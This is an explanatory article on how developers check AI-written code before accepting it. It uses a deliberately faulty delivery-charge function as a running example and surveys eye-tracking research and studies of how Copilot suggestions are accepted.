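# How developers inspect AI-generated code before accepting it

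## What does checking AI-written code before accepting it involve?

AI coding tools write code, either from a request in plain language or by continuing what a developer has already typed. Some work inside the developer's code editor. Others are coding agents, which edit files, run commands and deliver whole changes with little step-by-step direction. Normally, a person then decides whether to keep the code, and accepts it with a keystroke in the editor or by approving a proposed change. Checking is whatever the person does to find out whether the code is right. It can range from nothing to reading every line and running a set of tests.

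Developers now have a large amount of AI-written code to accept or reject. JetBrains, which makes code editors, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, respondents said that agents had fully written about 47% of the previous month's work code, and that they had written about 38% themselves with some AI help and about 27% with none. The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. The figures are also self-reported, so the agents' share is best read as roughly half. Answers varied widely, with around 22% of developers putting the agents' share above 80%.

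Some companies give higher figures for their own code. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), wrote in *Cloud Next '26* that AI now generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it. In *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, Thubron reports that Anthropic's finance chief said "90%-plus" on a podcast, and lists Microsoft at 20% to 30%. Thubron warns that the figures are not always comparable, because some count new code, some shipped code, and some any work done with AI help. All three companies also sell AI coding tools, which is a reason for some caution. Google's statement that engineers approve the code shows that somebody accepted it, but not how closely anybody read it.

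### A ten-line example

Suppose a shop charges 5 for delivery and ships orders of 50 or more free. A developer needs a function (a named, reusable piece of code) that works out what to charge, and an AI tool helps to produce this one in the language Python:

```python
def order_total(prices):
    """Total to charge. Orders of 50 or more ship free."""
    if not prices:
        return 0
    subtotal = 0
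    for price in prices:
        subtotal += price
    if subtotal > 50:
        return subtotal
    return subtotal + 5
```

Line 8 wrongly gives free delivery only above 50, so a customer whose goods come to exactly 50 pays 55. The sign should be `>=`, "greater than or equal to". Every other order is priced correctly. Goods worth 20 cost 25, goods worth 80 cost 80, and an empty basket costs nothing.

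### Grey text in the editor

Copilot, an assistant from the code-hosting company GitHub, shows suggested code in dimmed text at the cursor when the developer pauses. In GitHub's own example, the developer types the opening of a function that counts the days between two dates, and Copilot suggests the entire body. According to the documentation of VS Code, a widely used editor, Tab accepts the suggestion and Escape dismisses it, while other commands accept only the next word or line. Sometimes the developer can page through alternatives.

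A developer can sensibly accept a suggestion first and read it afterwards, because pressing Tab only adds text to an open file on their own machine. A single undo removes it, and no colleague has seen it yet.

Compilers, type checkers and tests can all catch errors in code, but of these only a test could catch the one on line 8. A compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and line 8 breaks none. A type checker, which looks for mismatches such as comparing a number with a word, would also pass line 8 because both sides of the comparison are numbers. A test runs the function on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. VS Code's documentation includes a practice function that adds up a list, with three tests: an ordinary list, an empty one, and one containing a negative number. Similar tests of the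 shop function, with baskets worth 20, 80 and nothing, would all pass, because only a basket worth exactly 50 exposes the error. The same page advises running the relevant tests before relying on an accepted suggestion, which helps only if the tests include an input that triggers the error.

### An agent's edit, shown as changed lines

Suppose the developer now asks for something larger, such as "add delivery charges to the checkout." A chat assistant might answer with a block of code for the developer to copy across, while an agent edits the files itself. It writes the same ten lines, alters the page that calls them, and perhaps adjusts a few other files. The developer then sees a diff, which shows what changed from the previous version, with removed lines in red and added lines in green. The faulty comparison is now one of many green lines.

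VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* describes a common arrangement in which the developer chooses Keep or Undo for a single change, a file, or all the changes at once. The edits are already on disk, so running the program runs the agent's version even if nobody has pressed Keep. Pressing Keep clears the "pending" mark but does not commit the change, that is, record it as a version in the project's history. VS Code's introductory page, *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, contradicts this documentation by saying that changes "are not saved until you explicitly accept them". A developer who believed the introductory page could leave an unread edit pending and think it harmless.

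The list of changes can also be incomplete. The Keep and Undo view tracks only edits that the agent makes with supported editing tools. If the agent changes a file by running a command or script, the change does not appear there, and the developer has to look for it separately.

The compiler and the tests can check the code as they did for grey text. The developer can also try the result. GitHub, writing about its Copilot app, recommends asking what has changed, whether it runs, and whether it works. For the shop, the diff shows what changed and starting the program shows that it runs, but the developer's answer to whether it works depends on which basket they try.

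### A pull request read by a second person

Once the developer is satisfied with the code, many projects have someone else review it in a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the shared project. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, the reviewer sees a conversation with the author's description, a tab with the results of automated tests and builds, and a tab with the diff. The diff lists files alphabetically, so the delivery function's position depends on its file name, not its importance.

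According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a second person, the reviewer, can comment, approve, or request changes. Administrators can require a set number of approvals before anyone may merge. Without that requirement, the review is a custom that a hurried team can skip.

Approving a change commits people to more than accepting it with Tab or Keep, because approval signals that the change is ready to merge. Once it merges, colleagues build on it and customers may soon pay the amounts it calculates. After that, the remaining safeguards are later tests, a colleague who happens to read the function, and a customer who notices that the bill is 5 too high.

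A reviewer brings fresh eyes and usually less context. In this example the rule about 50 stands in line 2, so a careful reader can hold line 8 against it. If the developer had put the rule only in the request to the agent, line 8 would look perfectly sensible, and the reviewer would have to ask what the shop intended. (Agents that write whole changes alter this kind of review in other ways as well, which is a subject of its own.)

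### Looking, understanding, judging, accepting

"Checking" covers looking at the code, understanding what it does, judging whether it does what it should, and accepting it. Developers can do some of these without the others. Suppose line 8 waives the charge for orders above 50, but the rule waives it for orders of 50 or more. A tired developer can look at the line without taking it in. Another can understand the line but forget the "or more" in the rule, and so accept code that wrongly charges for an order of exactly 50.

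Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, borrow the idea of situational awareness from research on people who supervise machines. It has three parts: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending them, and projecting what will happen next. They argue that people who monitor automation lose some of this awareness because they process the material more passively than people who do the work by hand. In some of the studies they review, programmers said they struggled to find errors in generated code because they had not written it. This evidence consists of users' reports and an analogy with pilots and air traffic controllers, so it makes the loss plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

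Developers also check code in ways other than reading it. In *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) repeat a list of methods from an earlier study of Copilot users: examining the code, running or testing it, relying on the editor's automatic analysis, looking up documentation, and "pattern matching". Simkute and colleagues describe pattern matching as a quick search for expected keywords or structures. It would miss the error in the shop function, which contains everything a reader might expect: a loop over the prices, a comparison with 50, and a 5 added at the end. A developer who barely glanced at the code but tested a basket worth 50 would catch the error. A short look is therefore weak evidence of a poor check unless we also know what else the developer did.

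Määttä and colleagues point out that different papers refer to checking AI-written code as verifying, double-checking, assessing or inspecting. They themselves used "validation" in a survey of 163 software professionals, then settled on "evaluation" for the interviews they plan. "Inspection" is best kept for looking at code and reasoning about it in order to judge it, so running a test counts as a check but not as an inspection.

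### Why a log shows only the acceptance

Acceptance is the easiest of these acts to count because editors can record every suggestion they show and every one the developer accepts. In *Taking Flight with Copilot*, Bird, Ford and colleagues define the two usual measures. The acceptance rate is the percentage of shown suggestions that the developer accepts, and the persistence rate is the percentage of accepted suggestions that remain unchanged after various intervals.

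Four developers could press Tab to accept the same eight-line suggestion, which contains a wrong sign, after checking it to different degrees. The first has read it carefully but missed the error. The second has not read it but plans to test it in a minute. The third has not read it and does not plan to. The fourth noticed the wrong sign but accepted the code anyway, because adding one character is quicker than typing eight lines. The acceptance log has the same entry for all four. The persistence rate would distinguish the fourth developer, who edits the code afterwards, but it would also pick out someone who renamed a variable and left the error in place.

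Bird and colleagues offer some evidence that people accept code they intend to change. They matched about 2,000 survey answers from Copilot users with usage data and found that acceptance rate correlated more strongly than persistence with how productive users felt. They interpret this as a sign that users feel more productive when they accept a suggestion, even if they have to edit it. The correlation was only 0.24, so other factors accounted for most of how productive users felt.

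With agents, a record that edits were accepted may not reflect a decision by the developer. Some VS Code sessions have a setting that keeps pending edits automatically after a delay, and VS Code also keeps a file's edits when a developer marks the file for the next commit in the source control view. Finding out whether anyone looked at the edits requires other instruments, such as eye trackers.

### Pair programming and the "AI pair programmer"

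GitHub (2021) called Copilot "a new AI pair programmer" when it launched the technical preview. Pair programming is an older practice in which two people write one piece of code together. Al Madi (2022), in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, describes a driver, who writes the code using the keyboard and mouse, and a navigator, who watches for defects and structural problems, thinks of alternatives and keeps the larger picture in mind. The two swap roles from time to time. In Bird and colleagues' description, the navigator also directs the driver's work.

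In their view, a developer using Copilot becomes the navigator while the tool writes the detailed code, so the developer's work shifts from writing code to reading and reviewing it. They saw early signs of this in a case study of only five professional Python developers, all new to Copilot.

The comparison with human pair programming is useful but loose. A developer using grey-text suggestions still types much of the surrounding code, and so does part of both the driver's and the navigator's jobs. A human navigator watches a function develop as the driver types it and can ask why line 8 uses "greater than". Copilot's suggestion appears within fractions of a second, sometimes as a complete block, and the developer can accept it by pressing Tab without discussing it. If checking in a human pair depends on watching and discussing the code as it is written, a developer reviewing an AI tool's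 suggestions won't necessarily understand the code as a human navigator would.

### Automation bias and over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it against other evidence. Al Madi worries that it leads programmers to accept suggestions without inspecting them, so that defects surface late in development, when they cost much more to fix. The concern is older than AI coding tools. Simkute and colleagues cite a spacecraft simulator study in which operators missed failures because they simply complied with the system's recommendations.

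Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI output when a reasonable check would have caught the error. Automation bias can cause it, and so can a deadline. The developer who pressed Tab to accept the shop function, then shipped it without reading or testing it, over-relied on the tool. If the tool had happened to write `>=`, the same behavior would have done no harm and would not have counted as over-reliance.

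Anyone who wants to calculate over-reliance must first decide what checking is "reasonable". It seems fair to expect someone who writes billing code to try a basket worth exactly 50, but perhaps too much to expect that for a throwaway script. Määttä and colleagues treat the standard as an open question, since what counts as careful enough varies with deadlines and with how well the developer understands the code.

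## How is a programmer's attention to code measured?

An eye tracker records where a person's eyes point many times a second, and software matches those positions with the code on the screen. These records could show that two of the four developers who pressed Tab had read the faulty suggestion and two had not. It would be hard to tell the two who read it apart, because both looked at the wrong sign but only one noticed it.

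### From the camera to a fixation

Most research eye trackers shine infrared light at the eye and film the reflections. The tracker works out the direction of gaze from the position of the reflection on the cornea relative to the centre of the pupil (Grabinger, Al Madi and colleagues, 2025, *A Cookbook for Eye Tracking in Software Engineering*). Before the task starts, the person looks at a set of known points, typically 5, 9 or 13, so that the software can match eye positions to screen positions. This calibration is most accurate near those points, and it degrades during the session, for instance when the person moves or the lighting changes.

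The eye tracker records a list of gaze positions and times. Software then sorts the list into fixations, which are pauses of the eye on one spot, and saccades, which are the jumps between them. Some programs classify points as a fixation if they stay close together for a minimum time. Others use speed, and classify points as a fixation if the eye is moving more slowly than a set limit.

Researchers choose the minimum time for a fixation themselves, and their choices vary widely. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counted a fixation when gaze stayed on one token, such as a variable name or a `>`, for more than 200 milliseconds. *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs* (Smith, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) set the minimum at 80 milliseconds, and *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source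 Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement* (Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues, 2006) set it at 50. A pause of 100 milliseconds on the `>` in line 8 of the shop function would count as a fixation under the two lower limits but not under the first. The same-token rule can also exclude longer pauses. If gaze rests for 300 milliseconds on the boundary between `subtotal` and `>`, and the software assigns half the time to each, neither half reaches 200. Fixation counts from different experiments are therefore hard to compare. Comparing two groups within one experiment is safer, since the same rule applies to both.

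The sampling rate limits how precisely a tracker can time these pauses. A 200-millisecond fixation spans 12 samples at 60 samples a second and 200 samples at 1,000 a second. The tracker can misplace the start or end of the fixation by up to about 17 milliseconds at the slower rate and about 1 millisecond at the faster one. This error hardly matters when a researcher adds up the time someone spent on a function over several minutes, but it matters more for saccades. Tang and colleagues recorded at 60 samples a second and counted a move between two fixations as a saccade if it took no more than 50 milliseconds, which is three samples. Uwano and colleagues recorded only 30 samples a second, so their shortest fixations contained one or two samples.

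### How far off the recorded position can be

Researchers usually give an eye tracker's spatial error as an angle. If the recorded gaze point is 1.5 degrees from the true one and the person sits 70 centimetres from the screen, the error on the screen is 70 × tan 1.5°, or about 1.8 centimetres.

On the screen that Uwano and colleagues used, a quarter of a line of 20-point text took up 5.4 pixels of 0.3893 millimetres each, so a line was about 8.4 millimetres high. An error of 1.8 centimetres is therefore a little over two lines, or about three in 14-point type. In the shop function, with a two-line error, a look at the faulty comparison on line 8 would be recorded as a look at the loop on line 6 or the final `return` on line 10.

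Some recent papers report much better figures. *GazePrinter* (2026), which describes a tool that uses experts' gaze to guide novices through unfamiliar code, reports mean accuracies of 0.10 to 0.13 at calibration. If those are degrees, the usual unit, the error is under 2 millimetres at 70 centimetres. But a tracker is at its most accurate just after calibration. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that its equipment can place gaze on a single line of 10-point text. On Uwano's screen such a line would be about 4.2 millimetres high, so the recorded point could stray only about 0.17 degrees from the middle of the line before it landed on the next one. The paper presents this as a capability of the device and names two different tracker models in describing the setup, so it would take better evidence to show that the tracking stayed this precise across a whole session.

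Drift is the main reason to doubt recorded fixations. As the eye tracker loses calibration, the fixations it records move away from where the person is looking, sometimes onto a neighbouring line. Programs that correct drift for ordinary prose rely on people reading from left to right and top to bottom, but people reading code jump back and forth. Grabinger and colleagues report that methods designed for code do better, but most remain below 70% accuracy. Researchers can reduce the problem by recalibrating between tasks, as Smith and colleagues did, or by enlarging the type. Tang and colleagues used 20-point type.

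### Areas of interest and the usual metrics

Researchers next divide the screen into areas of interest and count gaze in each. An area can be a token, a line, a function, or a whole panel of instructions. Errors in measured gaze position matter less when areas are large. With a two-line error, a look at line 8 is recorded outside an area that covers only that line, but a look at the middle of the shop function is still recorded inside the function. But a researcher who counts gaze only by function can't tell whether anyone looked at the `>`.

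Suppose a developer reads the shop function with five fixations: line 2 for 250 milliseconds, line 8 for 300, line 2 again for 200, line 8 again for 400, and line 10 for 250. The table gives the common metrics for this reading. The saccade length is calculated from the line height on Uwano's screen, 21.6 pixels, and ignores horizontal movement.

| Metric | Value in the example | Common interpretation | Rival interpretation |
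|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation count on line 8 | 2 | The line drew attention | The reader had trouble finding what mattered |
| Total fixation time on line 8 | 700 ms | The reader examined it carefully | The reader found it confusing |
| First-fixation duration on line 8 | 300 ms | The line took effort at first sight | The eye happened to land there and rest |
| Mean saccade length | 108 pixels | Short jumps mean detailed reading | Short jumps mean a novice working line by line |
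| Switches between lines 2 and 8 | 3 | The reader compared the code with the rule | The reader kept forgetting the rule |

Many trackers also record the size of the pupil, which researchers use to estimate mental effort.

### Following code that moves, and suggestions that vanish

To fill in such a table, software has to identify what was at each point on the screen at each moment. iTrace, a free set of tools that connects eye trackers to code editors, takes the screen coordinates of the gaze, gets the matching line and column from the editor, and then looks up the token. CodeGRITS, a plug-in for JetBrains editors, works in much the same way. In one record that Tang and colleagues published, 18 gaze samples over 286 milliseconds fall on line 26, column 12 of a file. CodeGRITS identifies the token there as the name `printSummaryView` and records that it belongs to a call inside a larger method.

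Editing breaks the link between a fixation and the code it landed on. In *gazel*, Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues (2021) give the example of a fixation on the word "frequency" in line 71. If someone then inserts a line at 66, "frequency" moves down, and a tool that looks for it on line 71 of the finished file finds blank space. Their program logs every edit, rebuilds the file as it stood at each stage, and matches each fixation with the version the programmer was looking at. It does not track gaze at the moment of an edit, because that gaze can't be clearly matched to the version before or after. Accepting a suggestion is an edit, often of several lines, so gaze is hard to record at the moment the programmer presses Tab, even if it was easy to record just before.

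A faster eye tracker doesn't necessarily help much if the plug-in that processes its samples is slow. An older iTrace plug-in for the editor Visual Studio took 15 milliseconds for a single lookup, and a tracker running at 60 samples a second produces a new one about every 17 milliseconds. In Fakhoury and colleagues' tests with simulated gaze, the plug-in kept 64% of samples at that rate, or about 38 a second, and 6% at 1,000 samples a second, or 60 a second. Their own plug-in, for the editor Atom, kept more than 99%.

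Attention to grey-text suggestions is even harder to measure, because they are not in the file until the developer accepts them. If a developer looks at ten grey lines and then keeps typing, the lines vanish, and no saved version of the file contains them. *PosEyeDOM* (Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz, 2026) adds that suggestions shift as the developer scrolls and vary from one line to many. The paper's tool is a Chrome extension that works with the web version of VS Code but not with desktop editors. It reads each suggestion from the structure of the web page, logs its position, wording and timing, infers whether the developer accepted it, and turns it into a labelled area of interest.

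CodeGRITS logs the acceptance of a suggestion as a timestamped event. In Tang and colleagues' sample log, a developer accepts a Copilot suggestion, jumps to a declaration elsewhere in the code 47 seconds later, and runs the program 83 seconds after accepting. Gaze is recorded on the same clock, so a researcher can tell whether the developer looked at the code before accepting it, afterwards, or both. The log also includes checks that involve little reading, such as running the program, which gaze data alone would not show.

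### From gaze to thought

Even a perfect recording would show only where someone looked. To draw conclusions about attention, researchers assume that people are thinking about whatever they are looking at, which is called the eye-mind assumption. Grabinger and colleagues warn that this assumption sometimes fails because the mind wanders. The tired developer who looks at line 8 without taking it in would still produce a normal-looking fixation.

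Smith and colleagues tried to measure attention by asking participants every five minutes, in a window on the screen, what they had just been thinking about. In 91% of the answers, participants said they were focused on the task, which left too few reports of mind wandering to compare attentive with inattentive gaze. The answers are also self-reports from people in a laboratory, who had reason to concentrate and perhaps to say that they were concentrating.

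A programmer can also read a short line of code without fixating on it. People see sharply over an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, which on many screens covers more than one line. A missing fixation is therefore weak evidence that the programmer did not read the line.

A long fixation is ambiguous in a different way, because both care and confusion slow a reader down. *GazeCopilot* (Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis, 2025) interprets it as a sign of sustained attention and deep processing, and also of complexity or ambiguity in the code. Smith's data do little to distinguish care from confusion, because average fixation length showed no clear relation to how hard a bug was. Fixations averaged 423 milliseconds on the bug participants rated easiest of eight and 380 milliseconds on one they rated among the hardest.

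Elfares and colleagues tested their interpretations of gaze with a system that described a programmer's signs of difficulty in writing, such as long fixations or a widened pupil, and asked Copilot to improve the code to address them. The 25 participants understood the resulting code better than code from a fixed prompt that listed every kind of difficulty. This suggests that the measurements were somewhat informative. But when a participant had triggered only some of the measures, the fixed prompt was also longer and asked for broader changes, so part of the gain may have come from Copilot changing less of the code. The cut-offs were based on the average gaze of novices reading well-structured code, and an ordinary reader could easily exceed an average without having difficulty.

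Researchers disagree most openly about saccade length. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, use it as a proxy for thoroughness, on the grounds that short jumps go with detailed reading and long ones with skimming. Elfares and colleagues associate short jumps with novices, who read line by line because they can't yet pick out what matters, and long jumps with experts. Both interpretations can be right, for different readers. The developer in the five-fixation example made the comparison needed to catch the error, between the rule on line 2 and the test on line 8, which took jumps of six lines. Reading lines 8, 9 and 10 in order would have produced much shorter saccades but given the developer no chance to notice the missing "or more". Equal saccade lengths in two conditions therefore don't establish that people checked equally well.

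Tang and colleagues measure the length of the eye's jumps between fixations, while Elfares and colleagues define that length as the distance between successive gaze points. Taken literally, the second definition includes the tiny movements within a fixation, which would lower the average.

Asking programmers about a replay of their eye movements can distinguish a line they skipped from one they judged to be safe. When Uwano and colleagues interviewed reviewers with only the code in front of them, most described general strategies. When the reviewers also saw a replay, they gave reasons for particular looks. One said he had not checked a loop's condition. Another had assumed that some input code was right because it was written in a typical way. These are memories prompted by a recording, so people may partly invent them.

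Laboratory conditions can change how people read. A chin rest improves tracking by keeping the head still, but programmers don't use one at work. Tang's participants were told to avoid large head movements, and Smith's could not leave the editor window. Khojah and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently in front of an eye tracker, and had their observer sit facing away. People who know a camera is following their eyes probably read more carefully than they would on a busy day at work. If so, these experiments likely overestimate how much developers inspect code, but differences between conditions are less distorted, as long as the camera affects both conditions alike.

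### Does looking at a fault help to find it?

Evidence links programmers' gaze to finding faults, so gaze metrics can help judge how well they check code. Most of this evidence comes from code written by people.

Uwano and colleagues gave five graduate students six C programs, each 12 to 23 lines long with one logical fault. One fault was similar to the shop function's, with a loop that used "less than" where it needed "less than or equal to". The students tended to skim the whole program before concentrating on certain parts, and on average they looked at 73% of the lines in the first 30% of the time. The researchers measured this first scan as the time a student took to read 80% of the lines. Students whose scan took less than 0.8 times the average needed up to 2.5 times the average time to find the fault, while those who scanned for longer found it faster than average.

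The result is more striking because the time to find the fault includes the scan, so a longer scan should by itself have made the total longer. But the result comes from only five people and 27 usable reviews. Better reviewers may also scan patiently and find faults quickly without the patient scanning causing the speed.

Smith's experiment is larger and closer to real work. Twenty-one programmers, nearly all students and many with industry experience, searched for memory bugs in three open-source programs of 50,000 to 1.4 million lines. They had a bug report and could read the code but not run it. Only about 18% of their answers about the bug's location earned full marks. Unsuccessful participants also fixated on the faulty line but did not recognise it as faulty. Successful ones came back to the line, spent longer on it, or both. They also returned more often to tokens they had already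 read and made shorter eye movements (saccades) between fixations, which gives some support to the view that short saccades go with careful reading.

Looking at the faulty line was thus not enough, and a study that records only whether developers looked at it would overstate how well they checked the code. Time spent on the line and return visits are better signs, but they may partly result from finding the bug. A person who recognises a bug has a reason to stay on the line, and these participants also had to enter its line number, which could send them back to it. Khojah and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Chandrika and colleagues that also found a correlation between fixation time on faulty code and the number of bugs found. That correlation could also partly reflect people looking longer at bugs they had already recognised.

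Smith's and Uwano's participants also knew there was a fault to find. A developer deciding whether to accept an AI suggestion has no bug report and doesn't know whether the code contains an error, so they may be less likely to spot it after looking at line 8 for the same two seconds.

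## Do developers look at editor suggestions before accepting them?

Developers never look at about half of the grey-text suggestions their editor shows them. *An Eye for AI* (Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz, 2026) tracked eye movements, suggestions and edits while 35 professional and student developers programmed. More than 75% of the suggestions they did look at went unused, and the average look lasted about 0.9 seconds.

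These figures describe how developers treat suggestions in general. They don't measure how often developers accept a suggestion without looking at it, which is what bears on careless checking.

### What happens to 100 suggestions

If the averages hold, a developer who is shown 100 editor suggestions looks at about 50 and uses at most 12 of those 50.

| | Used | Not used |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at | at most 12 | at least 38 |
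| Not looked at | *x* | 50 − *x* |

Here *x* is the number of suggestions the developer used without looking at them. The averages are compatible with an *x* of zero, meaning that developers looked at everything they used, but also with an *x* of 3. If *x* were 3, the developer would have used at most 15 suggestions, at least a fifth of them without looking, and the overall share of suggestions that nobody looked at would still be about half. The study's *Replication Package* (2026) contains the data and analysis scripts, and a companion website has playback videos of the sessions, so other researchers can search for such cases.

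Even an exact value of *x* would need careful interpretation, because short suggestions appear next to where the developer is typing. If the editor offers a closing bracket, the developer can see it without moving their eyes, and can sensibly accept it with no recorded look. The eye tracker can also record a look at the developer's own line as a look at the suggestion beside it, or the reverse. Many-line suggestions are easier to measure because the developer has to move their eyes to read them.

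Some of the 50 unseen suggestions were probably never on the screen long enough to read, because a suggestion may vanish if the developer keeps typing. But if the eye tracker made people more attentive than they are at work, developers at work leave more than half of suggestions unseen.

### What a developer can check in 0.9 seconds

The five-fixation reading of the shop function in the previous section took 1.4 seconds, not counting eye movements between fixations. A developer who stopped after 0.9 seconds would have looked at the rule on line 2, the comparison on line 8 and the rule again, then only just returned to line 8. That might be enough to notice the missing "or more", but only if they went straight to those two lines. Nobody could read all ten lines carefully in that time. For a suggestion that completes a single line, 0.9 seconds may be enough.

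The average is also a poor measure of how carefully developers checked the suggestions they accepted, because more than three-quarters of the looks were at suggestions they did not use. A developer can often reject a suggestion after reading one word, such as when it calls the wrong function or starts a loop that isn't needed. If developers spent half a second on each of the 38 unused suggestions, they could have spent about 2.2 seconds on each of the 12 used ones, and the average would still be 0.9. If they spent a full second on each unused suggestion, they would have spent only about 0.6 seconds on each used one.

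Alakmeh and colleagues are mainly concerned with how suggestions disrupt the developer's flow. They call each one a micro-interruption, a brief diversion of attention. Developers spend only about 45 seconds looking at suggestions for every 100 shown. If the interruptions do much harm, most of it must come from having to pick up the original train of thought again, which is harder to measure.

There is some indirect evidence that suggestions interrupt developers. According to Simkute and colleagues, programmers report losing flow when a long suggestion interrupts them. *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Ma and colleagues used wearable sensors and questionnaires to study developers interrupted in person and on screen. Some on-screen interruptions made developers take significantly longer to understand code, and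 interruptions while writing code were associated with more stress than interruptions during other tasks. But a developer can probably ignore grey text more easily than a person standing at the desk, and many seem to do so, since a high share of suggestions go unseen. 100 suggestions therefore probably cause fewer than 100 interruptions of the kind Ma and colleagues studied.

### Why an ignored suggestion does little harm

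Suppose the developer has typed the first seven lines of the shop function, and the editor suggests the last three, including a comparison that uses `>` where the rule needs `>=`. If the developer keeps typing without looking, the suggestion disappears, though the developer might still make the same mistake independently. If the developer presses Tab without looking, the fault stays in the file until somebody catches it.

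The finding that developers don't look at half of their suggestions doesn't measure over-reliance, because developers can over-rely only on suggestions they use. Someone who already knows what to type next has little reason to look at a suggestion. Suppose one developer ignores 50 suggestions out of 100, reads the rest, and accepts 12 that are all correct. Another glances at all 100 and accepts 40, including six with faults that a simple test would have exposed. The second developer has looked at twice as many suggestions but has over-relied on the tool six times, while the first never did.

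Developers who ignore suggestions can miss useful help. Fraser, Deng and Thai (2025), in *How customization supports developer engagement*, used eye tracking and interviews to study student developers with one to five years of Python experience. The students did two short tasks, one using an unfamiliar library and one working out what a cryptic function did. They gave nearly 19% of their visual attention to the AI chat during more mechanical work, such as installing packages and writing routine code, but less than 1% when they had to interpret code. They often preferred to work by hand to keep control and understand what they were doing, and ignored even accurate suggestions that would have saved time.

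These percentages are for a chat panel that students chose when to consult, so they can't be compared directly with how often developers look at grey text that appears automatically. They also measure how the students divided their attention, and a student could give the chat 19% of it while reading each answer carelessly. Still, Fraser and colleagues' interviews support a fairly benign explanation for ignored suggestions. The students who ignored the AI were trying to understand the code, which is close to the opposite of over-reliance.

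### Accepting first and reading afterwards

A developer who accepts a suggestion without reading it may still read it a few seconds later. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues described this habit in *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), an early study of Copilot. They asked 21 programmers to complete coding tasks and then review their own sessions, labelling what they had been doing at each point. One label was for checking a suggestion, and another was for accepting it and putting off the checking until later.

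Checking a suggestion after accepting it has practical advantages. The developer can't run or test grey text, and the editor's automatic checks don't apply to it. Once the developer accepts the suggestion, it appears in normal colours, the editor underlines any obvious errors, and the developer can run the program. The sample log from Tang and colleagues in the previous section fits this pattern, since the developer looked up a declaration and ran the program after accepting the suggestion. A study that counted only the times developers looked at grey text would miss both checks.

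Waiting also has risks. The developer may forget to come back, and a label that records an intention to check later is not evidence of a check. Once accepted, grey text looks the same as the rest of the file, so the developer has to remember which lines still need reading. The tool also bases its next suggestion on the code already in the file. If the developer accepts `subtotal > 50` and moves on to write the message that tells customers about free delivery, the tool may well suggest "Free delivery on orders over 50". The developer would then see a message that agrees with the code, though both would be wrong.

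Mozannar and colleagues asked programmers to recall, with the help of a recording, what they had been thinking, and people may remember themselves as more deliberate than they were. The study is also four years old, and its participants used an early version of Copilot. It shows that some programmers postponed their checks, but not how common the habit is now.

### When developers know what to type next

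How much a developer can judge from a quick look at a suggestion depends on what they already have in mind. Barke, James and Polikarpova, in *Grounded Copilot* (first released in 2022), watched 20 programmers use Copilot and distinguished two ways of working. In acceleration, the programmer knows what to write next and uses the tool to write it faster. In exploration, the programmer is unsure how to proceed and uses the tool to find options.

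During acceleration, the developer can compare the suggestion with the code they were about to type, which takes very little time if the two match. If the suggestion is `if subtotal > 50:`, a developer who was about to write `if subtotal >= 50:` might notice the missing equals sign within a second. The comparison is less reliable when the developer has a less exact idea of the code. If they were thinking only "check whether the total reaches 50", the suggestion would look like what they had in mind.

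During exploration, developers have no expected line to compare a suggestion with. They have to work out what the code does, and perhaps choose between several versions. Simkute and colleagues describe programmers who found this harder when Copilot listed its alternatives in a separate pane, away from the code they were meant to fit into. One wanted the tool to highlight the differences between suggestions. A 0.9-second look would be far too short to judge a long, unfamiliar suggestion, but it could be enough to decide that it isn't worth reading.

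The 0.9-second average combines looks from both modes across a whole session, which is another reason not to treat it as either careful or careless. The distinction between the modes dates from Copilot's early days, and it doesn't cover everything developers do. For example, the students in Fraser and colleagues' study were unsure what the cryptic function did but barely consulted the AI.

### Which suggestions developers accept

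In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the developer's own record predicted acceptance much better than features of the suggestion did, which one might not expect if developers judged each suggestion closely. They analysed six months of logs from 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company, where an in-house tool shows suggestions in grey text. The abstract gives 66,329 logged suggestions, but the training and test sets add up to 66,239.

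The researchers compared accepted and rejected suggestions on dozens of features. They counted a feature as important only if the difference was statistically significant and its size, measured by Cliff's delta, was at least 0.147. Cliff's delta is calculated by comparing every accepted suggestion with every rejected one. It is the share of pairs in which the accepted suggestion has the higher value minus the share in which it has the lower value. If there are no ties, a delta of 0.147 means the accepted suggestion has the higher value in about 57% of pairs, so a difference can meet the minimum and still be modest.

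Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted more suggestions, and a larger share of them, over the previous week. They were also more likely to accept one if they typically had longer gaps between suggestions, received longer suggestions, and waited longer for them to appear. Acceptance was more likely in projects with a higher acceptance rate and less code before the cursor, and in older versions of the editor.

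The length of an individual suggestion did not pass the test, nor did its generation time, its similarity to the preceding code, or the time of day. Jiang and colleagues still conclude that accepted suggestions are longer and slower to generate, and that developers will wait for better code. Their evidence is averages for each developer or project. These averages show that people who usually receive long suggestions accept more of them, but not that a given person prefers long ones.

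Jiang and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict whether a developer will accept a suggestion before it appears, so that a tool could hide the ones likely to be rejected. They trained it on the earliest 80% of the logs and tested it on the rest. It was right 97.3% of the time, but the published scores imply that developers accepted only about 10% of the suggestions in the test data, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time. In a better test, with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the network was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

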